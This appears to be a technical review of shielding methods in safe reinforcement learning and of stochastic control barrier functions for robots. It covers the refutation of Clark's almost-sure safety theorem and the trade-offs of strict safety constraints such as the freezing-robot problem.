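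*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares preemptive and post-posed shields. Preemptive shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm but can disturb learning. When the shield replaces the controller's proposed action, the training program must credit the reward to the action the robot carried out. Replacing actions can also slow exploration, so it helps to pick a substitute close to the original.

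### A game solved in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield for a model with finitely many states. The designer supplies a safety specification and a model of the environment, which may be coarse but must allow for everything the real environment can do. The specification can include rules about sequences of events, such as that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. A program converts this rule into an automaton that records how long the valve has been open. Combining the automaton with the model turns every violation of the rule into a bad state.

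The program then works backwards from the bad states to mark the dangerous ones, as if solving a small board game in which an adversary controls the environment. In an example by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. From one cell near a building, the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east, so the program marks that cell as dangerous. Marking takes time proportional to the size of the model. The finished shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked cell.

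Koenighofer and colleagues tested such a shield on a simulated drone that delivers packages while a second drone tries to hit it. The shielded drone never crashed, even during training, and learned the task in much less time than the unshielded drone. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many safety violations.

### Blocking actions by their probability of failure

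Worst-case shields are of little use when rare failures are possible. If the program assumes that a sensor may fail at every step, there may be no safe action left. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore assign each action a risk v(a). This is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking action a, assuming the controller makes the safest choice at every later step. If v* is the risk of the safest available action, the shield permits action a when

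κ v(a) ≤ v*

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with κ = 0 it permits every action.

Other shields compare the risks differently. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) limits the difference between an action's safety and that of the best action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an absolute limit on the risk over a fixed number of steps. The table shows the highest risk that each rule permits:

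| Rule | If the safest action has no risk | If its risk is 1% | If its risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, κ = 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 80% |
| Difference of one percentage point | 1% | 2% | 41% |
| Absolute limit of 1% | 1% | 1% | no action permitted |

Jansen and colleagues object to absolute limits because in some states every action is risky. But their ratio rule permits an 80% risk in the last column and forbids even a one-in-a-billion risk in the first. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise that uses an absolute limit, with the safest action as a fallback.

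None of these rules bounds the risk of a whole run, because v(a) assumes that every later action will be the safest one. Suppose a shield for the two robots permits any move that still lets them keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%. Aiming for a gap of 1.24 m carries a risk of 0.8%, and the robots could then aim for 2 m with practically no further risk, so the shield permits the move. But it also permits the same move at every later step, and robots that always make it will leave the safe set at least once in 99.97% of runs. The planners that start each new plan with a full risk budget have the same problem.

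Koenighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. A shield could count the risks the controller has already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. It could also forbid the risky action, but in other systems this may leave no permitted action. They keep the simple shield and accept its weaker guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds the remaining permitted risk to the state. Every controller that chooses from the shield's actions using only this extended state then meets the limit for the whole run, and the best such controller comes close to the highest reward any safe controller could achieve. The result applies to finite models. It does not remove the conflict between safety and freedom that Heck and colleagues identified, since a controller that has used up its permitted risk loses options it had before.

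A moderate limit on risk can help learning. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a drone in a simulation where the wind blew it off course 5% of the time. The drone learned faster and earned a higher reward with shields that permitted a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps than with no shield or a zero-risk shield. With the zero-risk shield, it learned to fly all the way around a building.

### Computing the shield while the agent moves

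Jansen and colleagues keep their models small by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as which rewards an agent has already collected. This made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller in their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, but one shield with a ten-step horizon still took about six hours to compute.

Könighofer and colleagues avoid most of this work by analysing only the decisions that come up. They tested the method on a two-player version of Snake in which a snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the program examines the possible situations at the next crossing. In 200 measured computations, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. But the time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and there is no upper limit on how long a single computation can take. The method is therefore better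 suited to agents that can wait for the result, such as a service robot at a junction, than to a drone in flight.

The Snake experiments also tested whether an agent can do without its shield after training. Könighofer and colleagues trained a snake to win by cutting off its opponent, and each version then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
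|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict (1% risk limit) | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive (50% limit), with the same penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained with a shield performed worse when it was removed, because they had never experienced the collisions it prevented. Penalizing blocked actions only partly offset this drop. The shield therefore has to remain in place after training.

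### Continuous states and a backup controller

Koenighofer and colleagues report that current shields can handle models with billions of states, but the grid for two robots already had 10^16 states. Computing the shield during operation doesn't solve this problem, because continuous noise can lead to infinitely many next states.

Model predictive shielding replaces the search over all actions with a test of one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) combines a learned controller with a backup controller and a set of states in which the backup can keep the system safe for ever. For a driving robot, the backup might brake, and the resting set would contain the states in which the robot stands still at a safe distance from obstacles. A state is recoverable if the backup can drive the system from there into the resting set within N steps without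 leaving the safe set. At each decision, the shield

1. simulates the learned controller's action for one step,
2. simulates the backup controller from the resulting state for up to N steps,
3. accepts the learned action if the backup reaches the resting set safely, and
4. otherwise carries out the backup's action.

Consider a robot 2.5 m from a wall, driving towards it at 2 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s² and decides what to do every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller proposes to accelerate. After this step, the robot would be moving at 2.1 m/s, 2.295 m from the wall, and would need 2.205 m to stop, so the shield allows it. If the controller then proposes to accelerate again, the shield brakes instead, because accelerating would leave the robot 2.08 m from the wall when it needs 2.42 m to stop.

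Without noise, this procedure keeps the system safe forever, provided it starts in a recoverable state. If the shield accepts the learned action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked this by simulation. If the shield uses the backup, the next state lies on the backup's path to the resting set, so the backup can still complete that path. If the system is already in the resting set, the backup keeps it there. Every state the system reaches is therefore recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

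The shield needs only one short simulation per decision and no grid. MAMPS, the braking shield of Zhang and colleagues, extends this scheme to several robots.

Noise breaks both halves of the argument. After an accepted action, the real next state differs from the simulated one, so it may not be recoverable. In the example, the robot has only 9 cm to spare after the first acceleration, so a gust that pushes it 10 cm towards the wall would make a collision unavoidable. The shield lets the learned controller go to the limit of what the backup can handle, where small errors matter most. Noise also pushes the system off the simulated path after the backup takes over. If the noise is unbounded, there may be no resting set in which the backup can keep the system for ever.

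### A backup with room for noise

For linear motion with Gaussian noise, a formula can give the probability that the backup succeeds. Li and Bastani developed robust model predictive shielding for nonlinear motion, assuming that the designer knows the motion equations and the noise distribution. Their backup is a tube-based planner that steers the system to a resting point, where a simpler feedback rule holds it. The shield simulates noisy runs and fits a tube of boxes to them. It accepts an action only if the tube lies inside the safe set and the last box lies inside the resting set.

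The guarantee covers one step. If the backup can recover from the present state with a given probability, the same holds at the next state, unless the samples were unrepresentative. This does not guarantee safety forever, which Li and Bastani acknowledge is impossible under their assumptions because a large enough disturbance can occur at any step.

The tests used two simulated particles moving among obstacles and a cart that balances a pole. Noise changed speeds by at most 0.01 per step. The robust shield had no violations in 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. The learned controller alone was often unsafe, and a shield that ignored the noise did only slightly better. In the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

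The implementation departed from the theory in two ways, so these results don't confirm it. It computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and it estimated the resting set from samples without proving that the backup could hold it. It also used only 1,500 samples. For that many samples, four state variables and 99% confidence, Li and Bastani's formula guarantees only an 84% probability that a box contains the state. (Their proof takes the complexity measure for boxes in n dimensions to be n, but it is 2n, and correcting this lowers the figure to about 80%.) Over seven steps, the remaining risks add up to more than 100%. The 150 runs without a violation are better evidence, and they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

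### Checking an action with random samples

A shield can also simulate the action and the backup many times with random noise, and accept the action only if every simulated run recovers. If the true risk were above δ, the chance that K independent runs all succeed would be below (1 − δ)^K. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such an action below c, it is enough to have

K ≥ ln(1/c) / ln(1/(1 − δ))

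*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) attributes essentially this condition to an earlier method, statistical model predictive shielding, which requires a known noise model. With c = 1%, a per-step risk of 0.01% takes about 46,000 simulations per decision. The paper gives that number for a risk of 0.001%, which would actually take about 460,000. At that lower risk, being 99% confident in all 1,000 decisions of a run would take more than a million simulations per decision.

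### Shielding with a learned world model

The designer often has no equations to simulate. Approximate model-based shielding instead learns a world model from camera images. The world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The shield uses it to simulate possible futures and overrides the learned controller if too many of them are unsafe.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, prove that m simulated futures estimate the probability of staying safe to within an error e, with confidence 1 − c, if

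m ≥ (2/e²) ln(2/c)

The theorem assumes that the learned model is almost exact. At every state, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's predictions and the true distribution must be at most e²/(2n²), where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Estimating the risk to within one percentage point over 20 steps with 99% confidence requires about 106,000 simulations and a divergence of at most 1/8,000,000. The theorem also covers only the risk estimate at a single state, so it doesn't bound the number of violations in a run.

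Their experiments used three tasks from Safety Gym. The baseline used the same type of world model but enforced its limit with a penalty weight on violations. The ranges below cover three versions of the shield:

| Task and frames of training | Violations with shield | Violations of baseline | Return with shield | Return of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million | 9,354–13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3–18.2 | 19.2 |
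| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | 29,720–30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2–10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | 11,423–14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9–8.9 | 11.2 |
| PointGoal1, 10 million | 17,049–19,039 | 46,153 | 16.6–19.5 | 19.7 |

The shields prevented 41% to 63% of violations but lowered the average return in every task. Most violations probably happened early in training, while the world model was still poor. The long runs had about two violations per 1,000 frames, compared with 9 to 14 in the shorter runs on the same task. Still, thousands of violations would be unacceptable for a robot that breaks when it hits something.

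### An analytic check with Gaussian processes

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 method replaces both the neural network and the sampling. A Gaussian process learns the system's motion from data and gives each prediction as a Gaussian distribution, which is wider where there is less data. The shield predicts the distribution of the state after each of the next N steps under the backup controller. It draws an ellipsoid around each prediction and accepts the learned action only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the resting set. Lowering the permitted risk enlarges the ellipsoids but does not increase computing time.

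The guarantee covers safety over a finite horizon. If each check permits a risk of 0.01%, the total risk over 200 steps is at most 2%, by the union bound. The guarantee requires a bound on the disturbances, a Gaussian process with reliable error estimates, and predictions that stay close to Gaussian. The designer must also supply a linear backup controller and a resting set in which it can keep the system despite every disturbance and measurement error. Someone must therefore know enough about the system's motion to construct both, even if the learner does not. Because the measurement errors are Gaussian, they are unbounded, so in general no backup controller can keep the system in the set despite every possible error.

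The ellipsoids are also too small. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the ellipsoids contain the predicted path with the required probability, but they use the number of standard deviations that applies to a single variable. With four state variables, a Gaussian state falls outside such an ellipsoid 0.8% of the time, not 0.01%. Many of those states would still be safe, so the true risk may be much lower, but the argument doesn't establish the 2% bound.

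At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of the ten tasks, in five runs each. The table gives the returns in five of the tasks. "Other shields" is the better of two versions of model predictive shielding, which had the exact equations of motion and faced no noise. CPO is constrained policy optimisation, and PPO-Lagrangian uses a penalty weight. Percentages are the share of safe runs:

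| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Other shields | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Obstacle course 4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

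Goodall and Belardinelli report the highest return among the fully safe methods in seven of the ten tasks, including two ties. They also acknowledge violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data. An agent that must never fail would therefore need that data from another source.

The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, stayed safe for 1,000 steps because the shield replaced the learned controller's action with the backup controller's at every step. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright and practically nothing for hopping forward.

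### How minimal is the interference?

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield forbids an action only if the adversary in its model could then force a violation. Model predictive shielding is stricter because it also forbids actions from which the chosen backup controller cannot recover, even if another controller could. For example, if a robot's backup can only brake, the shield stops the robot from driving quickly towards an obstacle that it could easily steer around. Könighofer and colleagues make a related point in favour of their own method, which lets the agent choose any action classified as safe, whereas model predictive shielding imposes a single replacement.

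In the two-robot example, the choice of backup determines which moves the shield permits. With noise of at most 0.6 m, a feedback rule that removes half of the gap's deviation from 2 m at each step needs a tube too wide to fit in the interval, so a shield with this backup has no resting set and rejects every move. A backup that removes 60% or more of the deviation can keep the gap in the interval from any starting point there, and the shield then permits every move that a perfect shield would.

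In Li and Bastani's experiments, a nonlinear backup could bring the pole upright from more positions than a linear one, and the shield that used it intervened less often. A shorter recovery time N makes a shield stricter, because the backup has fewer steps to reach the resting set.

A shield that interferes as little as possible at each step can still interfere constantly over a run. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a robot whose learned controller heads for its goal through a forbidden area. The shield brakes at the edge, the controller drives forward again, and the robot never finds the way around. They reduced this conflict by penalising the controller for unsafe behaviour during training, so that it was no longer trained only to complete the task.

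## Can a noisy system be kept safe with probability one?

Several of the methods described so far do not guarantee permanent safety when the noise is unbounded. Mestres and colleagues make the stronger claim that the state is certain to leave the safe set eventually. This is true of the two robots, but it depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. The question is harder in continuous time, and one published theorem about it is wrong.

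### Why the state eventually leaves

Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the controller does, the next state is unsafe with probability at least p, where p is greater than zero. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step, as for per-step safety, then gives an upper limit:

P(x(0), …, x(H) are all safe) ≤ (1 − p)^H

This tends to zero as H grows, however small p is. Remembering the past or acting at random doesn't help the controller, because p already allows for the best choice at each step.

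If the safe set is bounded, additive Gaussian noise gives such a p, because wherever the controller aims, the noise can carry the state outside the set. If the two robots aim for the middle of the interval, their gap leaves it only when the noise exceeds 1 m, or ten standard deviations, in either direction. The probability of this is about 1.5 in 10^23. Every other target is riskier, so this probability serves as p.

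### When the argument fails

Mestres and colleagues state the result for any unbounded noise, which is too general. Suppose the robots only had to stay more than 1 m apart, with no upper limit on their separation or their moves. They could aim for a margin of 0.5 m at the first step, 0.6 m at the second, and so on. The risks over all steps add up to about 2.9 in 10 million, so the robots would almost certainly stay safe for ever. No single p works here because the risk shrinks as they move apart. They still would not be safe with probability one, because a single risky step is enough to rule that out, but exit would be certain only if the risk persisted instead of shrinking this fast.

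The argument also fails if the noise can vanish. If all the noise comes from wheel slip, robots can keep a safe gap by stopping, because a stationary robot experiences no noise. Noise may also fade towards the edge of the safe set. For example, if each disturbance multiplies the margin by e^w, where w is Gaussian, the margin never reaches zero, even though w is unbounded.

Bounded noise permits almost-sure safety if the safe set contains a robust controlled invariant set, but such a set does not always exist. For example, there is none if the robots can change the gap by only 0.5 m per step and disturbances can reach 0.6 m. Six outward disturbances in a row, each of more than 0.59 m, push the gap out of the interval from any starting point. If the noise has some chance of producing such a run, the argument applies to blocks of six steps, and the robots are again certain to leave the interval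 eventually.

### How long "eventually" is

Suppose the robots have no control limit, aim for the middle of their corridor at every step and make ten decisions a second. The average number of steps before the gap leaves the corridor is 1/p. The table shows how this depends on the corridor's width, with the same Gaussian noise throughout:

| Width of corridor (m) | Chance of exit per step | Average time until exit |
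|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0027 | 37 seconds (370 steps) |
| 0.8 | 0.00006 | 26 minutes |
| 1.0 | 6 in 10 million | 2 days |
| 1.2 | 2 in a billion | 19 months |
| 2.0 | 1.5 in 10^23 | 200 trillion years |

In every row, the robots eventually leave the corridor with probability one. But they have only a 7% chance of lasting 1,000 steps in the narrowest corridor, while in the original one they would last about 15,000 times the current age of the universe. A statement that a system will eventually fail is therefore of little use to an operator unless it includes a time horizon.

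### Noise in continuous time

In discrete time, each disturbance arrives all at once, and the controller can respond only afterwards. Continuous-time models spread the noise out. They usually represent it by Brownian motion W, a random path without jumps whose change over a period of length t is Gaussian with variance t. The state follows

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW

The first term is the drift, which the control u can influence, and the second is the noise. The gap between the robots can no longer jump across the boundary of the safe set. It has to pass through every smaller margin first, so a controller that reacts instantly could push back harder as the margin shrinks. Almost-sure safety might therefore be possible even though Brownian motion is unbounded.

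Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, proposed two conditions for achieving it. Both concern the safety margin h. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for functions of a noisy state, gives

dh = μ dt + s dW

where μ is the average rate at which h changes and s is the strength of the noise in h. The zeroing condition requires that, wherever h is positive, the controller choose a control with

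μ ≥ −h

Without noise, a system stays safe if its safety margin h shrinks at a rate of at most h, because the margin then never reaches zero. Clark claimed in a 2021 *Automatica* paper that the same condition keeps a noisy system safe for all time with probability one.

The claim was attractive because the condition does not require extreme control near the edge of the safe set. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, add that zeroing functions also define the margin h outside the set. The controller can therefore use h to steer the system back if a modelling or measurement error has put it there.

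### The counterexample

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a system that has no control. The original theorem was Clark's. The state is Brownian motion, dx = dW, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The drift is zero, so the condition is 0 ≥ −x, which holds whenever x is positive. The theorem would therefore imply that Brownian motion never becomes negative. But Brownian motion that starts at zero is negative at any given later time with probability one half.

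Starting further from the edge only delays the exit. Suppose the margin starts at 1 m and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m per time step. If nothing corrects the motion, the margin reaches zero within 100 steps in 32% of runs and within 10,000 steps in 92%.

The condition limits only the average motion, and near the edge noise matters more than the average. Nishimura and Hoshino had already shown this with a controlled example. Their controller lets the state approach the edge at a speed equal to the remaining margin, which satisfies the zeroing condition. At the edge, the permitted speed is zero, so only the noise moves the state and can easily carry it outside. They had noticed that Clark's theorem contradicted a result in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which implied a positive probability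 of exit in finite time.

### The gap in the proof

In the proof, Clark picks a small positive level θ and divides time at the moments when h crosses it. Clark also constructs a second process that is easier to analyse, and aims to show by induction that h never falls below this process. The induction step is that if the comparison holds up to one crossing, it holds up to the next.

This covers all of time only if the crossing times grow without limit, and for Brownian motion they do not. Once the path reaches θ, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period starting then, however short. All the crossing times therefore coincide, and the induction covers only the time up to that moment.

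The proof by So and colleagues uses the symmetry of Brownian motion. However short a time after the path first reaches θ, it is below θ with probability one half, so it crosses back immediately with probability at least one half. By Blumenthal's zero–one law, an event that depends only on the first instant of a Brownian path has probability zero or one, so the probability of crossing back immediately must be one.

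Clark's paper also applies the flawed zeroing result to systems in which the control acts on the margin only indirectly, such as robots that control their acceleration, and to systems with noisy sensors. The paper tested the zeroing condition on a simulated group of agents that had to avoid collisions, but finite simulations could not have exposed the error if exits were rare.

### A condition that works

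Clark's other condition uses a reciprocal barrier function, which becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. The simplest choice is B = 1/h. The controller must keep B's average rate of increase at or below α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

If the safe set is bounded, α(h) never exceeds some constant C, and the averaging argument for barrier certificates shows why this works. If B starts at B(0), the share of runs in which it reaches a large number K by time t is at most

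(B(0) + Ct)/K

The bound shrinks to zero as K grows, and K can be as large as one likes, so the probability that B becomes infinite by time t is zero for every t. An ordinary barrier certificate has a fixed value at the edge, which limits how small its bound on the risk can be.

The original proof of the reciprocal result used the same faulty induction. So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result using local time, which measures how long a path spends at a given level and does not require counting crossings. Clark (2025), in *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, agrees that the zeroing theorem is incorrect and gives a corrected proof of the reciprocal result.

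The reciprocal condition can be rewritten as a condition on h. By Itô's lemma, the average rate of change of 1/h is −μ/h² + s²/h³. Requiring this to be at most α(h) gives

μ ≥ s²/h − h²α(h)

The zeroing condition lacks the term s²/h, which arises because noise raises the average of 1/h even when it leaves the average of h unchanged. For instance, at a margin of 0.2 m, 1/h is 5. If noise moves the margin to 0.1 or 0.3 m with equal probability, 1/h becomes 10 or 3.3, and its average rises to 6.7.

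### How hard the controller must push

Near the edge the term h²α(h) is negligible, so the drift away from the edge must be about s²/h. With ten steps a second, the robots' noise has a variance s² of 0.1 m² per second. A robot would have to move away from the edge at 1 m/s when its margin is 10 cm, 10 m/s at 1 cm, and 100 m/s at 1 mm.

The noise causes this, not the choice of a reciprocal function. Wang and colleagues compare a system with and without noise under the same reciprocal barrier, with the safe set x < 1. Without noise, the system moves according to dx/dt = x + u, and the condition requires u ≤ h³ − x, where h = 1 − x. At the edge this only demands a control of −1. Noise subtracts σ²/h from the right-hand side, so the required control goes to minus infinity. (Their paper prints twice this term, because it leaves out a factor of one half.)

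Unbounded control is not sufficient either. So and colleagues show that safety depends on how fast the ratio of drift to noise variance, μ/s², grows as h approaches zero:

| Ratio μ/s² near the edge | Can the margin reach zero? |
|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes, with positive probability |
| γ/h^p with p between 0 and 1 | Yes, with positive probability |
| γ/h with γ below 1/2 | Yes, with positive probability |
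| γ/h with γ of at least 1/2 | No |
| γ/h^p with p above 1 | No |

Here γ is a positive constant, and the noise does not vanish at the edge. A controller that pushes back in proportion to 1/√h can still fail, even though its force grows without limit near the edge. The reciprocal condition with B = 1/h requires γ = 1, twice the minimum of 0.5. Using 1/√h as the barrier function lowers the required γ to 0.75.

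The threshold of 1/2 also has a geometric meaning. Wang and colleagues note that the distance h of a d-dimensional Brownian motion from its origin has a drift of (d − 1)/(2h), so γ is (d − 1)/2. On a line, γ is 0 and two randomly moving points eventually meet. In a plane, γ is exactly 1/2 and they never meet, though they come arbitrarily close. This doesn't protect real robots, because they have to keep a minimum distance greater than zero, and the outward drift at that distance is finite.

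### Motors and computers have limits

Every motor has a maximum speed and force, so the drift it can produce is bounded. If the noise does not vanish at the edge, μ/s² is also bounded, and the system can leave the safe set. In a bounded safe set with noise of constant strength, it is certain to leave eventually. Robots that can change the gap by at most 0.5 m per step, or 5 m/s, could not satisfy the reciprocal condition within 2 cm of the edge. They can't count on staying further away, because a reciprocal barrier allows the gap to come arbitrarily close to the edge without reaching it.

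The controller's update rate also matters. In the 0.6 m corridor, robots that drove towards the middle at 5 m/s and could change direction instantly would stay inside for almost 700 years on average. Under the same noise, robots that update their commands ten times a second last 37 seconds at most. A digital controller holds each command until the next update, and meanwhile the noise can carry the gap outside. The discrete-time argument then applies, even with motors of unlimited strength. A proof of almost-sure safety in continuous time therefore does not carry over to a digital controller if the noise is Brownian.

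Nishimura and Hoshino reach a similar conclusion about continuous time. For a set to be safe with probability one, either the noise must vanish at its boundary or the control must generally become infinite there. They therefore propose a different barrier function for limited control, which they claim keeps the system safe for all time with a probability below one. This claim cannot be correct for a bounded safe set with constant noise. Their proof bounds the chance of leaving during a single approach to the boundary, but the state returns there repeatedly.

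Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise that requires μ ≥ 0, so the margin h must not shrink on average. A follow-up paper, *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions with Bayesian Inference for Unknown Stochastic Differential Equations* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), states that the system then stays safe forever with a probability of at least the starting margin divided by the largest possible one. However, no controller can meet this condition throughout a bounded safe set under constant noise, because where h is largest, any disturbance can only reduce it and the control has no immediate effect on it.

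### What became of the claim

So and colleagues list five papers that relied on the zeroing theorem. One, by Lin Song and colleagues, concerns networked multi-agent systems, and another, by Clinton Enwerem and John Baras, concerns collective control with noisy inputs. The five papers' methods may still work well in practice, but the theorem cannot support a claim that they are safe with probability one.

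Wang and colleagues had been more careful in 2021, deriving only a finite-time guarantee from the zeroing condition, with a probability that falls exponentially as the period gets longer. Their 2023 follow-up does the same and adds that the reciprocal condition requires unbounded control at the edge of the safe set.

*Automatica* published the refutation and Clark's reply in 2025, four years after the theorem. Mestres and colleagues cite the refutation alongside the original paper, and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) also cites the refutation. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still defines safety as staying in the safe set with probability one, but takes its zeroing condition from a later, refined version. Such a guarantee in a newer paper can be checked by seeing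 whether the required drift grows at least as fast as s²/(2h) near the edge of the safe set, or whether the noise vanishes there.

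## What strict constraints cost

Ruling out violations altogether may not be worthwhile, even when it is possible. The usual reason, given by Trevisan and colleagues, is that a planner that allows for every possible disturbance tends to be overly cautious, and in a crowd it may find no permitted move. The complaint that strict constraints are too conservative covers four separate problems. The controller may have to avoid states that are practically harmless, and sometimes no permitted states remain. The robots may take longer over a task or never finish it. The optimisation that chooses the next control may have no solution. Finally, a controller that learns by trial and error may never try some useful actions.

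### An empty set and a tiny risk

The two robots show an extreme case of the first drawback when noise can reach 0.6 m but control can correct only 0.5 m. No robust controlled invariant set then exists, so the worst-case method cannot certify any starting gap for more than five steps.

Now let the robots steer towards the middle of the interval at every step, as far as their limit allows, starting from a gap between 1.5 and 2.5 m. Suppose the gap eventually exceeds 3 m, and consider the last step before that at which it was 2.5 m or less. From there the robots aim for 2 m at most, and the noise adds a first shift w₁. At each later step the gap is above 2.5 m, so the robots close it by the full 0.5 m while the noise adds another shift. After n steps the gap is at most

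2 + (w₁ + … + wₙ) − 0.5(n − 1)

This exceeds 3 m only if the n shifts add up to more than 0.5(n + 1) m. No single shift exceeds 0.6 m, so n must be at least six. Six shifts would have to total more than 3.5 m, so each must exceed 0.5 m and their average must exceed 0.58 m.

The sum of six independent Gaussian shifts has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √6, or 0.245 m, so 3.5 m is 14.3 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by that much with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and cutting the noise off at 0.6 m lowers the probability further. The exit could happen at any of 1,000 steps and at either edge, so by the union bound the total risk is below 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Exits that take seven or more shifts add a negligible amount.

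The worst-case method therefore certifies nothing, even though the robots would almost never fail. That low failure rate depends on the shifts being independent, since a single long gust could produce all six.

The designer could also relax the worst-case method slightly by planning for shifts of at most 0.5 m and accepting that the guarantee lapses if a larger one occurs. The whole interval from 1 to 3 m is then invariant. A shift of more than 0.5 m has a probability of 5.7 in 10 million per step, so the risk over 1,000 steps is below 0.06% from every starting gap. This bound is far looser than the other one but takes one line to derive.

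Gao and colleagues compare a robust set with a probabilistic one for an unstable linear system whose two state variables must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/30 before they cut it off at 0.05. The probabilistic set necessarily contains the robust one, because their two-step method only adds states to it. The required probability is 80%, which means the added states carry a risk of up to 20%. They plot the two sets without giving their areas, so the size of the gain is unclear. The cut-off is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and ordinary Gaussian noise would exceed it 13% of the time. A bound that covered rarer disturbances would shrink the robust set further.

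### The last few centimetres

If the robots can move 0.6 m per step instead of 0.5 m, the whole interval becomes invariant. To drive as close together as the worst case allows, they aim for a gap of 1.60 m at every step. The noise then leaves them between 1.0 and 2.2 m apart, and from anywhere in that range they can reach 1.60 m again. The table compares this worst-case margin of 0.60 m with the margins that chance constraints require under the same bounded noise:

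| Permitted risk over 1,000 steps | Margin (m) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.59 |
| None | 0.60 |

Ruling out violations entirely requires the robots to stay 1 cm further apart than a one-in-a-million risk does, and 17 cm further apart than a 1% risk does. If each extra centimetre is always equally undesirable, the extra 17 cm is worthwhile when one violation is at least as bad as driving 17 cm further apart for 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours at ten steps a second. Many operators would accept that extra distance to avoid a collision that damages a robot.

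Guaranteeing safety requires little extra margin here because the noise is bounded at only six standard deviations. A chance margin depends mostly on the typical disturbance rather than the largest possible one, which determines the worst-case margin. With a standard deviation of 3 cm and the same 0.6 m bound, allowing a 1% risk over 1,000 steps would require a margin of only 0.13 m, but the worst-case margin would still be 0.60 m.

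### The frozen robot

The best-known example of a blocked task is the "freezing robot" problem, which Trautman and Krause (2010) described in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a robot drives among people and its surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a usable path typically exists.

Uncertainty about where pedestrians will go can make a robot freeze. A planner that predicts each pedestrian separately becomes less sure of their positions the further ahead it looks, until the possible positions fill the room. Some researchers therefore tried to improve the predictions or limit their spread. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that this can't solve the problem in general, because a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions.

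Suppose the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed. Each additional person takes up floor space, so the robot's best remaining path gets longer or passes closer to someone, and in a dense enough crowd no free path is left. A planner that must choose before it knows the paths can't do better on average. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to force the robot to go around them, even if they would have let it through.

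People get through such crowds by making room for one another. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together, using a joint probability distribution that favours paths on which everyone helps avoid collisions. He rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because that would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. If someone doesn't cooperate, new observations gradually outweigh the planner's expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around that person.

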